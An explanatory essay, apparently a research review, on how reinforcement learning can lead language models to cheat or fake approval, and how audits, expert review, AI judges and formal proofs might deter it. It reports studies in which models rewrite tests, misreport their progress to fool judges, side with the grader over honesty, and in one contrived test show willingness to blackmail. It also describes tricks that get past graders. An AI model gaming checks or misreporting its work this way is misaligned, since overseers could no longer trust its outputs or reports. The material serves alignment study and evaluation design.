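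The equation understates how much rarity hinders learning, because it lets training reinforce a tiny fraction of an attempt. Real training draws whole samples. In 10,000 samples, a one-in-a-million fake has about a 1% chance of appearing, so about 99 runs in 100 would have no fake to reinforce, however large its reward.

The steady growth rate also overstates how fast rare strategies grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its training, derives a different rule. Each update to a strategy is proportional to its advantage over the average reward times the probability of trying it. With two strategies, the log-odds then grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p)A instead of A. The table shows how long faking takes to reach half of all attempts under each rule, again with A = 0.5. The two rules measure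 time on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Share of fakes at the start | Time with steady growth | Time if growth also depends on p | Chance of appearing in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 13 | Almost certain |
| 1% | 9 | 108 | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1,013 | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 28 | About 1,000,000 | 1% |

Under the second rule, a strategy that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times longer.

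The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar rule to a real language model. Its developers fitted one constant for the speed of learning to a single training run, then used it to predict the gains in reward across 318 runs. They predicted changes in a behaviour more accurately when they used both its starting frequency and its reward advantage. They report that reward stops rising at roughly the level the model could already reach given several tries at each task, which fits the idea that training mostly amplifies what a model sometimes does.

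Larger training runs weaken this protection, since a run with ten million samples would include about ten of the one-in-a-million fakes. The share of fakes can also rise during training for unrelated reasons. This may have happened in Wu and Tang's experiment, where a new way of cheating began to work only after the models had spent some time solving problems properly.

The advantage can also change during training. Some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models got better at honest work quickly enough to overcome an initial advantage for bluffing. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, however, found that each reasoning pattern had a fairly stable success rate, and that training mainly changed how often the model used each one.

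Chance also affects which strategy a model learns. When Geodesic simulated two strategies with equal rewards and equal starting shares, different runs settled on different strategies, depending on which one the model happened to sample more in the first few steps. Small batches and large updates made the outcomes vary more. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues saw reward hacking begin at different times in repeated runs of the same training.

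### When models learn honest work first

Geodesic also modelled a system that can do 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them. If the system starts out equally likely to cheat or work honestly, it learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the system first learns to do the tasks honestly, because honest attempts produce most of its reward. With enough further training, it moves on to cheating, which earns 0.2 more reward per task on average.

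Some of the models in *Countdown-Code* turned to cheating after the share of arithmetic problems they genuinely solved had levelled off. Others abandoned correct solutions they had been finding, so cheating can take over without a plateau in honest performance.

The spread of cheating could also have caused the plateau in honest solutions, rather than the reverse, because each attempt that becomes a cheat leaves one fewer honest attempt.

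*Countdown-Code* varied what models saw before reinforcement learning, so it provides better evidence about the starting share. It first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every answer that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, usually after o4-mini failed to find a solution. That was enough for several models that had resisted cheating to learn it during reinforcement learning, but not for Llama3.1-8B.

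The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. A higher proportion of cheats led to earlier cheating in all three. In Llama-3.2-3B, the proportion affected only the timing, and the final cheating rate was around 80% of attempts in every case. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final rate, which levelled off at about 19% with the smallest proportion and at roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. The two-strategy model explains the Llama result but not the Qwen result, since nothing in that model stops a profitable strategy from spreading beyond 19%.

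The examples may also have determined which cheat the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's answers, almost always cheated by rewriting the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found a cheat without such examples, and always changed the target number to one it could reach. Both cheats pass the test, so the reward didn't favor either one. But the models also differ in size, which could account for some of the difference.

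Removing the cheats before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried.

Filtering often works less well. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a post from a Google DeepMind research team, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined unwanted traits that a version of Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. One of their hypotheses is that mild examples of a trait get past the filter. A cheat in *Countdown-Code* is easy to identify because it passes the test without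 solving the problem, but there is no such check for unsupported confidence or selective evidence.

### Strategies that work on many tasks

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task, and what it learns on one can carry over to another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives growth equations for competing strategies. The equations include a term for how much reinforcing one attempt changes the probability of another, even when the two answer different questions. A strategy that earns reward on many tasks can therefore become more likely on each of them through training on the others.

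An invented example shows why the variety of training tasks matters. Suppose strategies follow the steady-growth rule, with an advantage of 0.5, a starting share of one in a million, and 28 units of training in total. If all the training is on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind reaches half of all attempts. If developers divide the training equally among ten kinds of task, a separate trick for each gets only 2.8 units and reaches about four in a million. A strategy that works on all ten, and whose updates carry over completely, gets the full 28 units and reaches half. If only half of each update carries over to the other kinds, it reaches about 0.2%, so the result depends heavily on transfer.

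One strategy with this kind of reach, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to work out what the evaluator will reward and then do that. A reward-seeker does honest work where the evaluator can recognise it and fakes approval where faking scores higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training set-ups, and hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

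*Physics of RL*, a blog post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking competes with task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it wins, and the boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. But the model assumes that thinking about the reward improves performance on average, and that this skill transfers to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which the post calls probably unrealistic.

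The first assumption is the most doubtful on tasks with a good evaluator. Even if a model can predict that a grader wants a correct proof, it still has to produce one. A commenter on the post similarly argued that training should not favor a skill at pleasing the grader if that skill also requires the ability to do the task. Reward-seeking has a clearer advantage where graders want something the task doesn't require, such as a particular format, or where they miss flaws.

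Varied training also favours useful general habits, such as reading instructions closely and checking one's work. The same commenter noted that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect general strategies, but whether the network learns one that fakes approval depends on how often evaluators reward fakes.

### Does training make models follow the grader?

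Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. For the same reason, training on more accurately graded tasks does not remove reward-seeking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader to test whether they would side with it. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and another authority that prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If a model tends to side with the grader, the two copies should behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader rewards.

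They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but had to break the promise to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
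|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was to its advantage, and far less honest when it believed the opposite.

The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law generally rose during training. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the balance between them changed much less. This is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to anything it had recently read.

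Learning specific cheats can have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's average pull on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version trained to game its tests. The *Countdown-Code* models that had learned to rewrite a test file later also cheated on other programming problems by writing in the expected answers.

It is less clear how widely the o3 result applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. Either the amount of training or its variety could explain the difference, but comparing two developers' models cannot separate these explanations. The o3 results also come mostly from coding,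 where models see many signs of how a grader will judge them.

If a model does become a reward-seeker, the sampling barrier matters less, because the model can reason about what a new evaluator is likely to miss instead of having to find a separate fake by chance for each kind of task. Redwood Research expects such systems to need little training data to adapt, since they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward.

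### Reporting knowledge or predicting belief

A reward-seeker that answers questions would say whatever the evaluator will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines when a network would learn to do this instead of reporting what it knows.

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so the diamond still appears to be there. The system may represent the tampering internally, because it needs to predict what happens. The developers want to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

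Developers can train the network only on questions whose answers people know. Two different ways of answering score equally well on these. A "direct translator" finds the relevant part of the system's knowledge and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person looking at the same evidence would conclude. The two give different answers only when the person would be wrong, as when a tampered camera misleads that person. If training never includes such a case, which one the network learns depends on which is easier to build from what it already has.

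One argument for the translator is that it needs less computation. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator only has to read off the result, whereas the simulator has to model a person's reasoning and run through it, repeating work the system has already done. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising answers for the computation they use.

The opposing argument is that the result may be hard to read off, because the system might not represent anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond" or "the vault". If it follows events in terms that no person has used, translating them into an answer could take more machinery and more computation than imitating an observer. This difference could grow as the system improves, because its concepts may move further from human ones while the people it would have to imitate stay the same. Christiano and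 colleagues were looking for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary networks become human simulators.

Both faking approval and earning it are easier for language models because they learn from text written by people. This gives them extensive practice at predicting what people would think and say. The text also describes the world in human concepts, so translating what they know into those concepts should be easier for them than for a system that learned only from camera footage.

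Mistaken training answers favour the simulator when it would otherwise score the same as the translator. Suppose a model earns 1 point for matching the human answer, and people are wrong about 2% of the training questions. A perfect simulator matches them every time, while a perfect translator loses an average of 0.02 points per question. With steady growth, a simulator that starts at 0.1% would take about 345 units of time to reach half, compared with 14 when the advantage was 0.5. Accurate answers can delay the change for a long time, but even a small error continues to favour the simulator if it is consistent.

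### Honest work as the default

The same quantities can also favour honest work. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has read far more programs written to do a job than programs written to fool a test. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of helpful, truthful behaviour, a step sometimes called character training. Both stages should make honest attempts much more common than fakes.

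In Geodesic's model, if faking and honest work earn the same reward, this head start and the luck of early sampling decide which one wins. The more common strategy gets more updates, which makes it more common still. On pass-or-fail tasks that a model can reliably do, honest work should therefore displace cheating even if evaluators never catch a cheat. If cheating earns more, an honest start only delays it, but training may end before cheating takes over, or the model may become so good at the task that cheating no longer earns more. In *Countdown-Code*, six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning got better at the arithmetic and did not use the available cheats.

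Adopting a character could also be a general strategy. Engels and Nanda discuss the "persona selection model", on which training leads a model to take on the character of an assistant that would have given the rewarded answers. An honest assistant is a familiar character, and a model that adopts it has a way to handle tasks it never saw in training. Training on varied tasks might then favour honesty as much as reward-seeking. But on this view, rewarding even a few fakes is dangerous, because each is evidence that the assistant is the sort that cheats.

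Some experiments suggest that developers can train such a character directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, the traits carried over to new subjects and held up better when prompts pushed the model to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

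*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* objects that strong reinforcement learning does more than choose among existing characters. Under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how it reached its answer. This would be surprising if training only made the model more like one human character than another, so it is a good reason to doubt that character alone determines the outcome. However, strange reasoning can still lead to honest work.

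Character training faces a more direct difficulty because it also depends on evaluators. A model that has learned to predict what evaluators want can score well on honesty tests without becoming honest, just as the late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed the grader would reward it.

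## How far expertise, audits and checking tools can move the crossover

Evaluators partly control how often they reward fakes. They can catch more fakes, penalise caught ones more heavily, give better ratings to honest work that falls short, or make honest work easier to do. Each change alters a quantity in the break-even rule.

### How many outputs to audit

Take a fake that ordinary evaluation never catches. With the ratings in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, it gets 6.5 every time, half a point more than honest work. Now suppose the evaluator picks one output in eleven at random for an audit that always exposes a fake and cuts its rating to 1. The average rating from faking is then

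(10 × 6.5 + 1 × 1) / 11 = 6,

which is exactly what honest work gets. With slightly more audits, honest work is the better choice. If audits catch only half the fakes, the evaluator has to audit two outputs in eleven. In general, the share to audit is

(u − h) / [(u − c) × e],

where u, h and c are the ratings for an uncaught fake, honest work and a caught fake, and e is the share of fakes that an audit catches.

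| Average rating for honest work | Share to audit if audits catch every fake | Share to audit if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 27% | 55% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 3 | 64% | Auditing everything is not enough |
| 2 | 82% | Auditing everything is not enough |

The lower rows describe tasks that are hard for the system. On those tasks, an evaluator who misses half the fakes can't deter faking through audits alone, no matter how many they run.

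Rating admitted failure higher also reduces the auditing needed. If a system can't do a task, raising the rating for saying so from 2 to 4 cuts the share that must be audited from 82% to 45%, assuming perfect audits. Partial credit has the same effect when a system finishes most of a job and lists what is missing. Better tools or more time also help by making honest work easier. If honest successes get a 6 and honest failures a 2, raising the success rate from half to three-quarters lifts the average rating from 4 to 5, and the share to audit falls from 45% to 27%.

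Demanding more documentation can make faking more attractive. Suppose training penalises length, and honest work loses 0.3 points for including logs that a fake can omit. Honest work then averages 5.7 points, and the evaluator has to audit 15% of outputs instead of 9%, unless the logs also make fakes easier to catch.

These shares are averages, and a series of fakes can escape audit by chance. If a model tries a new kind of fake ten times while the evaluator audits one output in eleven, there is a 39% chance that the evaluator audits none of the ten. Training may then reinforce the fake well before the first penalty.

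### What experts catch

Real auditors also sometimes object to correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

If auditors of other work had the same error rates, each audit would lower a fake's rating by an average of 5.5 × 0.44 = 2.42 points and honest work's by 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points. The difference is 1.92, so the evaluator would have to audit 26% of outputs to cancel the fake's half-point advantage. Rating caught fakes −10 would reduce that to 9%. But honest work would be no better off, because each wrongly accused output would lose 16 points instead of 5. Honest work would lose about 0.14 points on average under the harsher penalty and 0.13 under the milder one.

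Noticing a flaw also doesn't deter faking unless it changes the rating. The experts rated the videos themselves, then could revise their ratings after seeing the AI judge's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the judge's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so they often recognised a bad output without acting on it.

These figures cover experts only. To measure what expertise adds, researchers would have to give the same flawed work to specialists and lay people, with short and long time limits, and compare how much of it each group approves. Under the audit formula, if both groups catch enough fakes to deter faking and false alarms are rare, a specialist who catches twice as many is worth up to twice the price per audit. On a hard task, lay evaluators may catch too few fakes for any number of audits to deter faking, in which case only specialists are useful.

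Experts get more from their time if they know where to look. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a blind expert review of 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted. Five were wrong. Adjusted for how the researchers picked the claims, this implies an error rate of about 3.2% among all 14,274 accepted claims. The mistakes were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

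Claims that a second AI judge had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen claims. That ratio is very rough because it rests on only five errors, but it suggests that an expert who starts with the disputed claims will find far more errors per hour. However, if an evaluator checked only disputed claims, a system would still be free to produce any fake that both judges accept.

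Experts sometimes agree closely enough for their judgment to serve as a standard. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored AI reasoning about 40 rare medical cases, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Specialists are less likely to agree this closely about a business strategy or a new research idea, so a low rating there may reflect the auditor's taste as much as any flaw.

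### AI critics and graders

AI graders cost far less than experts, and some are good at narrow comparisons. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings and rejected the other two, which the annotators had accepted. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which AI judges had flagged answers that avoided a known error. None was a real false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained a different mistake.

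Open-ended criticism is less dependable. The five models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) always objected to something when asked to review a flawed claim. One of the researchers read 100 of these reviews and found that only 44 identified the actual flaw, while the rest objected to something else. An evaluator who rejected any work that drew an objection would reject every fake, but would reject honest work just as often if the models object to sound work as readily. The objections are more useful to an evaluator who checks whether they are right.

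Graders can also give too much credit to fluent explanations. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four AI judges 142 outputs that physicians had marked as failures, along with the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialist medical model, passed every one it could score. All four judges were small or old by 2026 standards, so current models may do much better.

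*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested what happens when a system misreports its own progress. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 records of AI agents using websites, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one record, an agent booking a hotel for 30 March had clicked on 31 March. In the original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select the 30th. In the rewritten version, it claimed that it had done so and that the site had confirmed the date, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success.

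Fabricated progress of this kind raised false approvals by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o went from approving just under a third of the failed attempts to approving over half. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, had a smaller effect of 5 to 10 points. Judges that interpreted images better, such as o4-mini, were harder to fool. The researchers had another model write the false accounts, so the experiment measures how vulnerable judges are, not how often agents would learn to exploit them.

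Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Taking a majority vote over more judgements and letting a judge reason for longer also reduced the effect, but neither removed it. Judges that became harder to fool also became worse at recognising real successes, by 10 to 20 points under the strongest remedies. Hiding the reasoning altogether removed this way of cheating, but the judges then misread some of the actions, which lowered their performance by up to 13 points.

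A stricter judge may leave the crossover almost where it was, because it can reject more real successes as well as more fakes. Suppose a judge gives only a pass or a fail, approves 80% of real successes and 50% of fakes, and never approves an admitted failure. A system then gets approval more often by faking if its chance of succeeding honestly is below 62.5%. If a warning lowers the judge's approval rates to 65% and 40%, that threshold falls only to 61.5%.

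### Comparing answers with a reference

A grader is harder to manipulate when it only has to compare a response with a known answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested three simple tricks on four small models acting as graders. Two of these models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, also acted as test-takers. The test-takers padded their answers, hedged between several answers when unsure, or gave the correct answer first and contradicted it later. All three tricks lowered average scores, except with one very small grader on one set of questions.

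Khatore and colleagues also found pass-or-fail grading harder to game than partial credit. On the harder question set, hedging turned a fail into a pass in at most 9% of cases, but raised a partial-credit score in 13% to 49%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because, under partial credit, any rise counted as a success. Pass-or-fail grading still rewards guessing.

The graders in *CLExEval* had the correct diagnosis and still passed many failures. One likely reason is that they were scoring a whole chain of reasoning on several qualities, including how well it communicated, whereas Khatore and colleagues told theirs to judge only whether the content matched. A reference answer protects graders from being fooled only on the points it settles. The method also needs a known answer, so it suits training problems that have one much better than new research. The tricks were fixed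 in advance, so the results don't show how the graders would fare against a model trained to beat them.

### Proofs about software

Machine-checked proofs remove the need to trust the worker's account. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Formal proofs of software security used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The Russian technology site OpenNET explains the method in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The libraries already had tests that fed them many varied inputs to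 see whether they crashed. The researchers converted these tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, but a person needs to check only the statements and the assumptions behind them.

Those statements cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries, running on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library could satisfy all of the statements and still return wrong answers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that formally verified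 systems can still have bugs.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% were tied to a separately defined requirement. The proof was no evidence that the others produced correct results, though many may have, since the method didn't require such statements.

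Vempaty and colleagues' system tied every program to a defined requirement, but 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. A verified program can still be wrong if the requirement is too weak. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, but the formal requirement is only that the result must not be negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

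One remedy is to test the formal description against something the AI system did not write. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied Python's internal functions into Lean. Before trying to prove anything, they ran each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A different agent then reviewed each copy. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. This approach requires a working program to compare with, which a developer building something new does not have.

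### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Evaluators can also change a system's output so that a weaker evaluator can follow it. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a smaller one judges them. The first model alternates between a helpful role, writing correct solutions, and a sneaky role, writing wrong ones, both meant to convince the verifier. The verifier is retrained on both kinds and learns to tell them apart, so the first model has to make its helpful solutions clearer to distinguish them from the sneaky ones.

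This can make the solutions worse. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a model trained this way got 60% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger gap with older, smaller models: 22% compared with 57%. They suggest that part of the gap may be because the model had no room to reason before writing its solution.

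A loss that large could outweigh the benefit of the clearer format. If honest successes get a 6 and honest failures a 2, cutting accuracy from 57% to 22% lowers the average rating for honest work from 4.3 to 2.9. With Steinhardt's ratings for fakes, the evaluator would have to catch 66% of them, instead of 40%, to keep faking from scoring higher on average. The clearer format would therefore help only if it made fakes much easier to spot.

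Kim and Lee avoided the loss by dividing the work. They trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answers, in a form the verifier could check. Accuracy stayed at 56.9%. After they retrained the verifier once, the sneaky version of the second model still found convincing false solutions, but needed more training to do so. The verifier was another small model, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

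### Better checks also select for better fakes

The main objection to all of these measures is that when an evaluator improves a check, training reinforces the fakes that still get through, so the crossover may move without disappearing. Kim and Lee's second round illustrates this.

Under the previous section's growth rule, with steady growth, fakes that started at 0.1% of attempts took about 14 units of training to reach half. If a better check blocks 95% of these fakes and misses the rest every time, the survivors start at 0.005% and take about 20 units. The check adds about 6 units, less than half the original time, even though it looked 95% effective when the developers tested it. By the end, nearly all the fakes the model produces are ones the check misses, so its success rate on the old fakes is a poor guide to how well it catches the new ones.

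The objection is weaker in two cases. The first is when the surviving fakes are so rare that training may never sample one. The second is when the remaining fakes are harder to produce than honest work or get less reward, so the check doesn't have to block them all. This may be why a strong verifier did so much better than a weak one in the rubric experiments. But a more capable successor could produce the remaining fakes easily, so developers would have to test the check again with each new model.

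Random audits that establish the truth avoid most of this problem because they don't target any particular kind of fake. Running the program, repeating the experiment or opening the original files is as likely to expose an unforeseen trick as a familiar one. Auditors who only read the system's report more carefully will still have blind spots, which the system will learn to exploit during training.

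### Independence, random selection and withheld results

A check therefore stays most useful when it relies on evidence that the worker didn't write and can't alter, and when the worker can't predict which outputs it will cover. Both requirements are expensive to meet. Auditing one output in eleven during a training run with a million attempts would mean about 91,000 audits, or roughly 400 years of work if each took a specialist a day.

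Qualified reviewers are already scarce. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source projects by May 2026, and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them (8.3%). Of the reviewed reports, 90.8% described real flaws. Anthropic blamed the low review rate on a shortage of reviewers, even though a specialist can often check this kind of report by trying to trigger the bug.

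Developers could save money by auditing mainly the tasks where faking approval should first become easier than earning it, as long as they randomly choose what to audit within each kind of task. They could also use cheap AI graders for most of the grading and experts to measure how often those graders are wrong.

Evaluators who want both to deter faking and to measure it need two sets of audits. An audit deters faking only if its ratings count towards the reward, but training then starts to favour whatever the auditors miss. Although results withheld from training can't deter faking, they avoid this problem and so give a much more trustworthy estimate of how much of it gets through.

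To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are fakes, auditors must find none in a second set of about 300 chosen at random, and even then the result covers only the kinds of fake they can recognise. Developers must also avoid using the results to choose between models. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one that does best in the withheld audit is selecting for passing it, though far more weakly than if they had trained on thousands of attempts.
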